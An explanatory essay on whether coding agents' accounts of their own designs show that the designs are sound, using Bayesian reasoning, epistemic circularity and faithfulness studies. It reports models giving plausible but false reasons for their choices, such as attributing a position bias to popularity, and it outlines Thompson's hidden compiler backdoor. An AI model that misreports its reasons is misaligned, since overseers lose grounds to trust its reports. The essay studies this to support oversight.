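# Can an AI's explanation of its own design show that the design is sound?

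## What is a supervisor asking for when an AI explains its design?

A coding agent is a language model that reads, writes and runs code over many steps with little human input. A person gives it a goal, such as adding refunds to an online shop. The agent opens the relevant files, edits them, runs the program, reads the error messages and tries again. At the end it usually submits a pull request, which is a proposed code change with a written description. Someone then decides whether to merge it into the system.

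Agents of this kind are recent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's staff copied short snippets out of a chatbot between 2023 and 2025, while its agents now run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. In one example, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, Anthropic's model, little more than some text about the incident and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one environment setting at a time, found the debugging flag behind the crashes, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, when Anthropic would normally expect it to take two or three days.

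A supervisor responsible for an AI's work often has not read it, but can ask the model to explain it. The model's reply is its account of how the system works, why it is designed that way, and whether it meets the need. The design is how the system is divided into parts and the rules by which those parts work together. The account may not match the artifact, which is the code, configuration and data that actually run.

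### How much code agents write

The highest figures come from the companies that sell the models and do their own measuring. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic reported that Claude made more than 90% of "contributions" in September, in the stock-market filing covered by Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

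The step from 80% to 90% may be smaller than it looks. The May figure counts lines merged to production, and Anthropic considers it conservative because its leaders already put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) pointed out that the filing doesn't define "contribution". Anthropic also concedes in the filing that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an earlier 90% claim about the company in 2025.

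Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), reported in *Cloud Next ‘26* that by April 2026 AI generated 75% of the company's new code, with engineers approving it. The share had been 50% the previous autumn, and Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) gives 25% for 2024. By October Pichai was calling the number "meaningless" because, he said, AI now influences every part of the code Google touches, as Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* reported. He preferred to cite results. In the four weeks after the release of Argon, Google's Gemini 4 model, engineers submitted 30% more code changes and reversed a third fewer of them, according to Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'*. The fall in reversals is more informative because it bears on whether the code worked, but four weeks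 is short, and engineers reverse a change only after someone notices a fault.

Elsewhere the shares have been lower. Fortune (2026) reported in January that AI was writing about 30% of the code at Microsoft, a figure from April 2025. It also cited a study in *Science* that found AI had written about 29% of Python functions from the United States on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site. The gap has probably narrowed since. @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*, a Japanese trade-press summary of GitHub's annual report, reports that more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 started from an agent's draft, up from 17% in March.

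For a supervisor, the volume of code matters more than the percentage. In the three months to the end of September, the average Anthropic engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, according to company figures reported in Business Standard. Reading all of it at the 2024 pace would take more than 45 times as long. Anthropic had already named human code review as a new bottleneck in June, when engineers were contributing eight times as much code as in 2024. Yet Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company also tells investors it does not expect to be able to safely let Claude build successive frontier models entirely by itself, without meaningful human oversight or understanding. If people cannot read everything but still have to understand it, asking the AI to explain what it built takes the least effort.

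### Three questions in one request

"Explain your design" runs together three questions, and an answer to each is a claim about a different thing.

- *Why did you build it this way?* The answer is a report on the model's reasons. It is true if those reasons actually drove the choice, and reading the code cannot settle that.
- *What does it do?* The answer is a description of the artifact. Anyone with the code and enough time can compare the two.
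- *Is it fit for its purpose?* The answer is a verdict. To judge it, a person needs the artifact and also a specification, which is a statement of what the system must do.

A supervisor who asks why a design choice was made may want to know what led to it or what reasons support it. A human architect who sat through the meetings can often answer both at once. When agents delegate to other agents, the model that answers may not have written the part in question, but it can still produce a sensible argument for the design. If that argument is correct, it justifies the design, but a supervisor would be mistaken to take it for a history of the decision.

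A hypothetical payment service, built by several agents for an online shop, shows how the answers can differ. Networks sometimes lose replies. When the shop gets no reply, it sends its request again, so a customer could pay twice for one order. To prevent this, the shop attaches a key to each payment, a unique label that stays the same on every retry. The agents say the service charges each payment exactly once because every request carries a key that the service looks up before charging.

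The code runs in this order:

1. Receive the request with its key.
2. Look for the key in the database. If it is there, return the earlier result and stop.
3. Charge the card.
4. Store the key in the database.
5. Reply to the shop.

Suppose the service crashes between steps 3 and 4. The customer has paid, but the database has no record of the key. The shop receives no reply, so it retries. Step 2 doesn't find the key, so step 3 charges the card again.

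Swapping steps 3 and 4 would not fix this, because a crash between them would then leave a stored key but no charge. The retry would find the key and stop, and the customer would get the goods for free. A crash can always fall between the two steps because the card company makes the charge while the shop's own database stores the record. A sound design needs another safeguard, such as a card company that recognises the key and refuses to charge twice for it.

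The account correctly says that every request carries a key and that the service looks it up before charging. The stated reason, that the agents added the key to prevent double charges, may well be true too. But the verdict is false. It doesn't follow from the description, although the word "because" joins the two in a sentence that reads naturally. The account leaves out when the service stores the key, which would have revealed the fault.

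A sound design can also come with a false explanation. Suppose the service works, but the agents copied its pattern from an older module and told the supervisor that they had weighed three alternatives. Their verdict that the design is sound would be true even though they misreported their reasons. Or they might say that the key lookup happens inside the payment module when it happens in a gateway in front of it. The service would charge correctly today, but an engineer who believed the explanation could later remove the gateway as redundant, which would break the service.

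The verdict also depends on a specification that nobody in the example wrote down. "Exactly once" could mean only as long as nothing crashes, in which case the agents were right. A shop owner would hardly accept that reading, but nothing in the account rules it out. The published interface would not help her either. According to InfoQ's *Comprehension as an Architectural Characteristic*, written by participants in a training programme for software architects, an interface schema gives the shape of requests and responses, the preconditions and the authorisation rules, but does not show whether a client can safely send a request twice. The payment service's schema would list a field for the key and would be the same with or without the fault.

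### What people want from an explanation of architecture

Software teams were explaining systems to each other long before AI agents wrote any, and there is some evidence on what they look for in an explanation. In *From Expert to Novice*, Rukmono, Zamfirov and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 software professionals, nine who gave explanations of architecture (another word for design) and eight who received them. The researchers had hoped to observe real sessions, but only one company was willing, so the findings rest on what people remember and say they prefer. They recruited partly through their own contacts, and with only 17 people, the counts are best read as a rough guide.

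Participants most often wanted to hear about behaviour, meaning what the system does as it runs, and logical structure, meaning the parts and how they relate. Seven participants mentioned each. Only three mentioned the machines the software runs on, and three mentioned how developers organise its files. Participants also cared a good deal about the reasons for decisions. One architect told the interviewers, "The first question is always, 'Why?'" A reviewer with 35 years of experience was not satisfied with the answer "Because it makes it more modifiable", since one could say it of almost any system. The reviewer wanted to know which changes this business expected and how this structure made them easier.

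People asked for descriptions and reasons, and seldom for a verdict. Only two of the 17 said an explanation should cover qualities such as security or availability, and both did so in passing, though three said that questions about scaling, speed and the like do come up. One architect added that a fine architecture is no use if it exceeds the budget, which concerns a part of fitness for purpose that no diagram shows.

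The imbalance probably arose because most of these explanations were meant to help a newcomer or an outside partner start working on a system. Where the system already had users, they had in effect been testing it for years, so nobody needed the explanation to establish that it worked. A service that agents finished this morning has no such history. Its supervisor may receive the same kind of explanation and take it as evidence that the service works, although such explanations were never meant to show that.

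The interviews also give some support for asking questions. Six of the eight people who received explanations had met outdated or inconsistent documentation, and they got past it by asking questions. One described a diagram that connected a block to five others, while the speaker explained only three of the connections. When the listener asks about the other two, it sometimes turns out that the speaker had a reason for leaving them out, and sometimes that there is an error. Two of the architects said that asking for reasons had exposed places where the system differed from its intended design. In the payment service, "when do you store the key?" is a question of that kind. To ask it, the listener has to notice that something is missing, which is harder when the explanation is polished.

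### Fluency, verification, certification and local understanding

After hearing the account of the payment service, a supervisor may say that she now understands it. That could mean several things.

It could mean that the account was easy to follow. Fluency is how smooth, coherent and confident an explanation sounds, whether or not it is true. The sentence about the key is fluent. So is a used-car seller who describes a car's history without pausing, and who would sound the same if the gearbox were failing.

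Verification means establishing by an independent check that an artifact meets a specification. An independent check is a test or proof whose result does not depend on the builder's word or mistakes. A diner who adds up the restaurant bill from the menu prices is verifying it, and the result does not depend on the waiter's honesty. The result is also narrow, since the diner learns nothing about the kitchen from a correct total. InfoQ makes the corresponding point about software, that a reviewer cannot simply read code and trust its description of itself. The builder who introduced a fault also wrote the comments and function names.

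Certifying a design means giving others enough reason to rely on it without checking it again. Lift passengers, for example, rely on an inspector's certificate and don't look at the cables themselves. Approving a pull request often works the same way, because few people go back to a change once a colleague has approved it. According to @IT, by September 2026, 90% of the pull requests on GitHub that showed signs of an agent's involvement were merged within two weeks, compared with about 86% of the others. Those rates don't measure what anyone checked before the merge. If a reviewer approves a change only because its description is fluent, everyone who relies on that approval is trusting a judgment the reviewer had no good grounds to make.

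Verified local understanding, the most modest of the four, is a person's ability to say correctly what one bounded part does and why, confirmed by checks that don't rely on the model's explanation. Someone has this kind of understanding of one circuit if they say that the third switch in the fuse box cuts the kitchen sockets, flip it, and see the fridge go dark while the hall lamp stays on. They may not understand the rest of the wiring. People can easily lack even this much understanding of their own work. InfoQ describes an experienced engineer who, during a client demonstration, needed considerable time to work out code she had shipped a week earlier.

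One newcomer whom Rukmono and colleagues interviewed thought that asking a what-if question was a sign of progress, because a person who can ask it is already close to the answer. For the payment service, the question would be what happens if the machine fails just after the charge. If a supervisor asks herself this, works out from the code that the customer pays twice, and has someone stop the service at that point to check, she understands steps 2 to 4. She may still not know how the service handles a refund.

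## How strong is a good explanation as evidence of a good design?

A supervisor who has checked steps 2 to 4 of the payment service still has to decide whether the rest is sound. She probably doesn't have time to check every part as closely, but the agent can explain the rest in a minute. Some practitioners now routinely rely on such explanations.

### The case for reading the documents and not the code

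rdmueller's post *arc42* defends this practice without much reservation. arc42 is a template for describing the architecture of software, which Gernot Starke and Peter Hruschka created more than twenty years ago. One heading, the building block view, covers the parts and how they fit together. Another covers how the parts interact as the system runs, and others cover the decisions behind the design and the ideas that recur throughout it. The agent fills in the template, and rdmueller reviews the resulting document and leaves the code unread.

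In rdmueller's view, early AI-written documentation was useless because it only restated the code. An agent that builds a whole feature from a specification makes the decisions itself, so rdmueller believes it knows why every line exists and can document the reasons. The same agent can write 10,000 lines in an afternoon, and nobody is going to review that much code properly. Some faults are also easier to see in an overview of the system than in the code. Suppose an agent opens a second pool of database connections (a set of open connections that many parts of a program share) because it did not know the system already had one. rdmueller thinks a reader would spot this in the building block view in two seconds, without going through 47 source files.

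An AI agent explaining its own design has the code at hand and can answer questions at any level of detail, which a human architect often can't do two years after the project. Reading code line by line is a poor way to find a duplicate pool, and a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation looking for problems will sometimes find them.

But the document could also miss the duplicate pool. The agent opened that pool because it didn't know about the first one, and if it writes the document from the same knowledge, the building block view will show one pool and look tidy. The view will reveal the fault only if something, such as a script that lists every place where the code opens a pool, has gone through the whole system first. rdmueller describes a working habit and doesn't count the faults that the documents revealed or missed.

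### What a convincing account does to the odds

Suppose the supervisor already thinks the design is probably right, because most of this agent's designs have been. How much a convincing account should raise her confidence depends on how often she would hear an equally convincing account of a wrong design. The likelihood ratio captures this by dividing the probability of the evidence if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* also calls it the Bayes factor.) If the ratio is 1, the evidence is equally likely either way and should not change her confidence.

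Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that tells people how to revise a belief in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* gives the odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds represent her belief before she sees the evidence, and the posterior odds represent her belief afterward. A 90% chance that the design is right equals odds of 9 to 1.

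To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the prior probability that an agent's design is right is 90%, and the agent gives a convincing explanation for 95% of its right designs and 85% of its wrong ones.

1. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.12.
2. The posterior odds are 9 × 1.12, or about 10 to 1.
3. Odds of 10 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 91%.

So a good explanation has raised her confidence by one percentage point. By comparison, if 99% of right designs and 20% of wrong ones pass a test, its ratio is 4.95, and a pass would take the odds to about 45 to 1 and her confidence to about 98%.

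Counting designs gives the same results without the formula. Out of 1,000 designs, 900 are right and 100 are wrong:

| What the supervisor learns | Right designs | Wrong designs | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The account is convincing | 855 | 85 | 91% |
| The account is poor | 45 | 15 | 75% |
| The design passes the test | 891 | 20 | 98% |
| The design fails the test | 9 | 80 | 10% |

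If she approves every design that has a convincing explanation, she will approve 85 of the 100 wrong ones, compared with 20 if she approves every design that passes the test.

A poor account lowers her confidence by fifteen points, while a convincing one raises it by only one. She learns little from a convincing account because 940 of the 1,000 designs come with one, so she already expected it. Poor accounts are rare, so a poor account is stronger evidence against a design than a convincing one is for it. Even so, three out of four designs with a poor account are right, so she should take it as a reason to examine the design more closely, not to reject it.

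The result depends heavily on how many wrong designs come with a convincing account. If the share were 19% instead of 85%, hearing a convincing account would provide as much evidence as the test. Experiments can estimate such shares by showing people explanations of both right and wrong answers.

We have reason to expect that many unsound designs will come with convincing explanations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. One competitor to "the design is right" is "the agent misunderstood what we wanted and carefully built the wrong thing". A convincing explanation does not undermine that competitor, because an agent that had misunderstood would give one too.

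### One mistake behind both the design and its defence

Suppose the shop owner tells the agents to give free delivery on orders over £50. She means £50 after discounts, but the agents take it to mean before discounts. They build a delivery service that works out its charge from list prices, before the discount service runs. A customer with a £60 basket and a £15 voucher pays £45 and still gets free delivery.

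When the owner asks the agents to justify the design, they reply that the delivery service does not depend on the discount service, so she can change either without touching the other. This is true, and it is a respectable reason for choosing an architecture. They add, correctly, that they have tested the rule. Their test checks that a £60 basket with a £15 voucher gets free delivery. The code, test, documentation and explanation are consistent because the agents based them all on the same misreading.

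This is a common-cause error, meaning one mistake that corrupts both the work and the check on it, and it affects tests as well as explanations. The test in the calculation caught 80% of wrong designs, but a test that expects the wrong answer will pass every design that gives that answer. For errors of this sort, the test's likelihood ratio falls towards 1, as the explanation's does. To catch the fault, the owner needs evidence from a different source, such as receipts from before the agents took over. *The Model Cannot Mark Its Own Work* (petermccannstrain) states the requirement that a checker must be able to fail in a different way from the thing it checks.

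Asking the model to defend its design again adds little evidence. Arbital points out that taking logarithms of the odds form turns multiplication into addition, so the strengths of several pieces of evidence can be added up. On that scale, the test is as strong as a little over 14 convincing accounts, so 15 would be enough to match it if they were independent of one another, both given that the design is right and given that it is wrong. But 15 answers from one model with one reading of the £50 rule are far from independent. If the first defence was convincing, the second almost certainly will be too, whether or not the design is right. The second answer therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and the supervisor's confidence should stay near 91%.

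A fresh session with no memory of the first helps if the misreading was an accident of one run, but not if the model usually reads such sentences that way. Another model might read the rule differently, but researchers have to measure how often models share mistakes.

When the owner asks again whether the design is sound, the agents give the same defence, so a different question can be more useful. If the owner asks what a customer pays for a £60 basket with a £15 voucher, the agents give a figure that the owner can see at once is wrong. This works even though the agents don't know they made a mistake, because the owner knows what the rule should be.

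### What an account can add

When a model explains a system, it has two things to draw on: the artifact, and whatever else it knows. That includes its general training, the specification as it understood it and any record of the work. If a reader had already taken in the whole artifact and everything the model knew, the account could tell her nothing more about whether the design is right. With X for the artifact, K for the model's knowledge and A for the account:

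P(design is right | X, K, A) = P(design is right | X, K)

If the model runs a new test while explaining, the result becomes part of K, and a log of the test is better evidence of that result than the model's summary.

Accounts are useful because no supervisor knows all of X and K. Some of the information available to the model is not in the code. It may report that it tried the card company's own protection against double charges and gave up when the test account rejected it, or that it assumed no more than a hundred orders a minute. It may also report that it never tested the crash case. Such an admission usually deserves more weight than praise for its own design, because a model that had tested the crash case would seldom deny it.

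An account also makes the artifact easier to check. The supervisor might need an hour to discover that "the service stores the key in this file, just after the call to the card company", but only a minute to check it once she has been told. After she has checked it, her belief rests on the code, not on how convincing the account was. The ratio of 1.12 applies to a supervisor who notes only that the explanation was convincing. If she checks each step of an argument in the account against the code, she can reasonably end up much more confident than 91%.

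A reader can't check a step that the explanation leaves out. In a hypothetical case from petermccannstrain, a model approves a refund because the customer booked 12 days ago and the policy allows 14. Its reasoning is orderly and entirely true. But the booking record also holds a promotional code that makes the booking non-refundable. The reasoning never mentions the code, so someone who reads only the reasoning can't discover the problem. petermccannstrain calls a model's reasoning "testimony, not a verdict". The reasoning is worth keeping because it can reveal confusion or a hidden assumption, but it may be enough by itself only when little is at stake. A one-in-eleven chance of a fault may be tolerable in a chart that three colleagues look at, but it would not be in a service that charges cards.

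### Would this condemn human design review too?

Software teams have long found design reviews worthwhile, even though human architects also misread requirements and confidently defend the resulting designs. If an agent's explanation is weak evidence because the same error can affect both the design and the explanation, an architect's presentation should be weak evidence for the same reason.

The objection is partly right, because a meeting in which an architect presents a design and everybody nods shows very little. But in a good design review, people who did not build the design question it, and they know things the architect may not. One of them ran the previous system, and another deals with the customers who use vouchers. They can ask about a £60 basket and know what the answer should be. This makes the review a partly independent check, and a supervisor could hold one for an agent's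 design too.

The likelihoods may also differ between people and language models. A person who has muddled a design often explains it badly, with hesitations and contradictions, because explaining a design takes much the same understanding as getting it right. If only half of wrong human designs came with a convincing explanation, the ratio would be 1.9, and the supervisor's confidence would rise from 90% to about 94%. Language models write smoothly about almost anything, including their own mistakes, so their fluency is probably weaker evidence that a design is right. This comparison is a guess about both people and models. If architects turned out to explain their bad designs as convincingly as their good ones, the sensible response would be to rely less on architects' presentations rather than more on agents' accounts.

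### Better models and their track records

As models improve, supervisors can be more confident in their designs, mostly because the prior probability that a design is sound goes up rather than because the explanations become more reliable evidence. If an agent gets 99% of its designs right, a supervisor can be 99% confident in a design before hearing any explanation, and a convincing one raises her confidence only to 99.1%.

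As models improve, their accounts could become stronger or weaker evidence. A better model may notice and report more of its own faults, so fewer wrong designs would come with a convincing account, and each one would be stronger evidence. Or the model may just become better at explaining any design, including a wrong one. If 95% of wrong designs came with a convincing account, the ratio would be exactly 1 and the account would provide no evidence.

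A high prior is in effect a track record, and someone has to establish it without relying on the agent's own accounts. Philosophers use the term epistemic circularity for defending a source's reliability with premises from that same source. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* cites the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who thought this as ridiculous as trying to find out whether a man is honest by asking him. The man would say yes whether or not he was honest, so his answer has a likelihood ratio of 1.

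The circular reasoning can be harder to notice. In Jonathan Vogel's example, a driver called Roxanne has never checked whether her fuel gauge is accurate. Each time she reads it, she believes it and notes that the gauge and the tank agree. After many such notes, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. It may well be, but she would have noted the same agreement if it were broken.

If reviewers merge pull requests because the descriptions are convincing, a company that counts those merges as successes has a record like Roxanne's. Counts of changes that failed in use, or that engineers had to reverse, are a better guide. The record also has to come from similar work. For example, if 90 out of 100 routine upgrades turned out well, that would not justify a 90% prior that the design of a payment service is good.

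Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, gives a reason to doubt that the supervisor can avoid the circle by asking the agent only about particular matters, such as crashes, and never about its own reliability. He imagines Raymond, a visitor to an island where knights answer yes-or-no questions correctly, knaves answer incorrectly and fools answer at random. Raymond asks a stranger whether he is a knight. Every knight and every knave would say yes, as would half the fools. If the three types were equally common, a yes would raise the chance that the stranger is a knight from 33% to only 40%. Barnett argues that Raymond should not trust a source of unknown reliability on any matter, and that the stranger's own reliability is just a special case. By the same reasoning, a supervisor who has no track record for the agent does no better by asking about crashes, unless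 she can check the answer.

Other philosophers, whom Barnett calls credulists, hold that a person can sometimes justifiably believe a source without first having reason to think it reliable. They hold this partly because stricter rules could rule out all knowledge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody can show that perception or memory is reliable without using perception or memory. A coding agent doesn't raise this problem, because people can measure its record independently by running its software and watching what happens.

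*Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* argues that it is dogmatic to believe a witness is reliable solely because the witness claims to be, but that a rich body of testimony, used critically, can help to gauge the witness's reliability. A supervisor could ask the agent forty detailed questions and look for contradictions, which would probably expose an agent that was making up its answers as it went along. But if she looked only for contradictions, she would miss the fault in the delivery charge, because the agents applied their misreading consistently throughout.

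### Gödel, Löb, Rice and Thompson

The argument about likelihoods depends on how often a wrong design comes with a convincing explanation. Some famous results in mathematical logic and computer science seem to prove that no system can verify itself, but none of them gives that frequency.

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, is that no consistent formal system containing a certain amount of arithmetic can prove its own consistency. A formal system consists of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them, and it is consistent if it never yields both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent system can prove any statement, including that it is consistent. So if a system with that much arithmetic proved its own consistency, the proof would be no reason to trust it.

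Martin Löb's 1955 theorem bears more directly on whether a system can establish that its own results are true. Löb showed that a system can prove "if this system proves A, then A is true" only for statements A that it can already prove, so it cannot guarantee in advance that everything it proves is true.

Both of Gödel's theorems concern what can be derived inside a single system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that a system might still be shown to be consistent by other means, and that for many theories this is possible. The theorems also don't transfer easily to coding agents, because an agent's explanation is not a derivation from axioms, and whether a shop charges a card twice has nothing to do with the consistency of arithmetic. The encyclopedia also reports wide agreement that attempts to prove from Gödel's work that human minds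 surpass any machine fail. An argument from Gödel to the unreliability of AI explanations would need a similar leap in reasoning. At most, the theorems offer an analogy for seeking assurance from outside the system.

Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 theorem shows that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. For example, suppose an algorithm could always tell whether a program ever charges a card twice. For any program Q that has nothing to do with cards, we could write a new program that runs Q and then charges a card twice. The new program charges a card twice exactly when Q finishes, so the algorithm would also reveal whether Q finishes. No algorithm can do that for every such Q.

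Despite this limit, people can prove that one particular payment service charges each customer once. Engineers can also build a tool that never passes a faulty program but rejects some sound ones. The limit applies to automatic checkers as much as to a model that explains code, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, demonstrated a practical attack. A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into the binary code that a machine runs, and the compiler for the C language was itself a C program. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained how he used this to hide a back door:

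1. He changed the compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a password of his own that would let him in as any user.
2. He changed it again so that, whenever it compiled a new copy of the compiler, it put both changes into the copy.
3. He compiled this version, installed the binary, and deleted both changes from the source code.

In the attack Thompson's lecture describes, clean source code produced a compromised compiler, and the login program kept its back door "with no trace in source anywhere". An agent could truthfully explain every line of that source code without mentioning the back door. A supervisor who read every line herself instead of relying on documents would miss it too, so a check has to cover the binary that actually runs. An annotator of the lecture points to a countermeasure in their own doctoral dissertation. Thompson suggested that it may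 be more important to trust the people who wrote the software. When a coding agent wrote it, that trust has to be based on the agent's track record.

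## How accurately do models describe what they built and why?

If people have to trust an agent on its track record, that record should cover its explanations as well as its software. An agent can be wrong about what its code does or about why it built the payment service as it did. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it gives the real reasons for the choice. Reading the code can't show whether an explanation is faithful, so they have to test this indirectly.

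### Is an explanation a record of anything?

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argued that a model's explanation of its output is just more output. A language model generates text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another. When a user asks it to explain an answer, it predicts a new series of tokens without using a log of the computation that produced the answer. A real explanation of that computation would refer to the training data, the model's parameters or its activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it runs). If the model has no access to these facts while it generates an explanation, the explanation cannot reflect them.

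Sarkar calls a model's explanations of its own output "exoplanations", because they come from outside the process they seem to describe. One of his examples is the New York lawyers who filed a brief with cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had tried to check a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT answered that it was and that legal databases listed it.

Sarkar's argument shows that a model's explanation isn't automatically a record of how it reached its answer, but not that such explanations are usually wrong. A model explains an answer using the same parameters that produced it, usually with the question and answer in its context. Whatever made it give weight to a patient's age could also make it mention age in its explanation. Sarkar himself notes that people seldom explain their actions in terms of neurons, and that their explanations still work well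 enough for everyday purposes. Later studies have tested whether models' explanations work well enough, though not in direct response to Sarkar.

A coding agent is often in a worse position than the model in Sarkar's argument. If a supervisor asks on Thursday about a design from Monday, the agent may be running in a new session without Monday's conversation. It then has only the repository (the stored code and its history) and any notes from the earlier session. To explain why the service looks up the key before charging, it infers a likely reason from the code, as a newly hired engineer would. A note from Monday is better evidence of the real reason, though Sarkar's argument also applies to the note.

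### Testing an explanation by what it predicts

Suppose the agents say they added the key because the shop retries lost requests. An observer who believes them should expect no key if the specification rules out retries. Changing the specification and running the agents again would test that prediction. An explanation has high counterfactual simulatability if it helps an observer predict what the model would do with a changed input.

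Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran a test of this kind on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Most of their questions came from tables of real records, such as patients who might have heart disease or employees who might leave their jobs. The test had four steps:

1. A model reads a short description of a patient, answers yes or no, and explains its answer.
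2. The researchers pick a similar patient from the same data, who differs in at most two features, such as age.
3. Another model, the predictor, guesses what the first model will say about the new patient. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model gives its answer, and the researchers score both guesses.

They repeated this for 7,000 pairs of questions, with five different predictors. A predictor that already guesses well has little room to improve, so they divided the improvement by the largest one possible:

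normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For Qwen 3 32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the predictors were right 71.18% of the time without explanations and 81.44% of the time with them:

(0.8144 − 0.7118) ÷ (1 − 0.7118) = 0.1026 ÷ 0.2882 ≈ 0.356

The explanations removed about 36% of the predictors' mistakes. Gains across all 18 models ranged from 11% for the smallest Qwen model to 37% for Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. Size made no clear difference among the strongest models, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both had gains of 28%. The explanations clearly contained some information about how the models decide.

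The gain averaged 43% on questions about diabetes but only 6% on moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. On those dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B scored −30%, meaning the predictors did better without its explanations.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. For the strongest models, the share was about 7%. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, though anyone who believed the stated principle would have expected it to drive on.

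Models don't always give the same answer twice, so bad explanations don't account for all of the remaining error. Even a predictor that always chose Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would have scored only 78%. Part of the gain from explanations came from correcting the predictors' tendency to predict too many changed answers. Explanations roughly halved this mistake among the three weaker predictors. The two strongest made it less often and gained only about 5 percentage points in accuracy, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. An experienced supervisor who can already guess what an agent would do may also gain less from its explanations.

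### Explanations of unexpected behaviour

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, found no such benefit when they studied models' responses to real users' prompts. They had a strong model read the responses and pick out unexpected behaviour. It then edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collected new responses to each version, and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. An edit counted as making a difference if it changed that rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as making no difference if the change was 15 points or less.

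Five predictors then had to identify which edits made a difference, once with only the conversation transcript and once with the model's own explanation as well. Neither Qwen3-8B's explanations nor those of the much larger Qwen3.5-397B improved the predictions.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tasks may explain why their result differs from Mayne's. A patient's record has perhaps ten named features, and a model can give a useful explanation by naming the two that mattered. In an ordinary conversation, the cause could be any phrase in the prompt or the order of a list. The behaviours were also surprising, so the obvious explanation was more likely to be wrong. Both models came from the same family, and other models might explain such behaviour better.

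A model can give a plausible but wrong reason for its choice. A user gave Qwen3-8B a list of 14 television shows and asked for a short story about two of them. The model chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, all 30 times, and its reasoning attributed the choice to the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it only 4 times out of 30. A coding agent that picks the first library in a list could likewise attribute its choice to the library's popularity.

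Some software decisions, such as choosing between two databases on stated criteria, are like the questions in Mayne's study. An agent's explanation of such a choice may well help predict what it would choose under other criteria. But supervisors often ask for reasons because something looks odd, and the explanations in the study didn't help when behaviour was unexpected.

Training made the explanations more specific but not reliably better. Karvonen and colleagues used the results of such investigations to train both models to name causes and the experiments that support them. These explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse, because the models now confidently described specific causes and were often wrong.

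The researchers also tried three tools that read a model's activations directly, which is closer to what Sarkar would count as a real explanation. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, a predictor scored 0.814 with the transcript alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with the tools. One tool describes activations in plain English. Its descriptions often mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but when the first caused the second, they said so only 0.6% of the time. For now, a supervisor can't solve the problem by reading the model's activations.

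### Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?

People who ask the builder for an explanation, rather than another expert, assume that the builder knows something others don't. Researchers who study language models call this privileged access. Mayne and colleagues tested for it by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were better, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalized gain. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with an outsider's. Across the five families, an outsider's explanation gave about 88 to 95% of the benefit of the model's own. Any capable model that saw the question and the answer could therefore provide most of that benefit.

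In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a larger advantage after training. They took activation patterns from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and trained several models to describe the kind of text, such as city names, that triggers each pattern. A judge scored how closely each description matched a reference. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76 out of 100 on its own patterns, compared with 70 for Qwen3-8B and 64 for the much larger Llama 3.1 70B.

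Some of that advantage probably comes from compatibility. The activations of Llama 3.1 8B don't fit directly into a model of another size, so the researchers had to add a layer that translates them. When they trained that layer beforehand, the 70B model's score rose from 64 to 74. Llama 3 8B, a closely related model that needs no such layer, scored 77, as high as Llama 3.1 8B itself. Without training, Llama 3.1 8B scored only 40 on its own patterns. So a model may be well placed to learn to describe itself, but a supervisor can't assume that it can do so without training.

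Karvonen and colleagues looked for the same advantage and didn't find it. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. They are unsure why Li's result differs, and suggest that the effect may be fragile or may need more training data when the behaviour is so varied.

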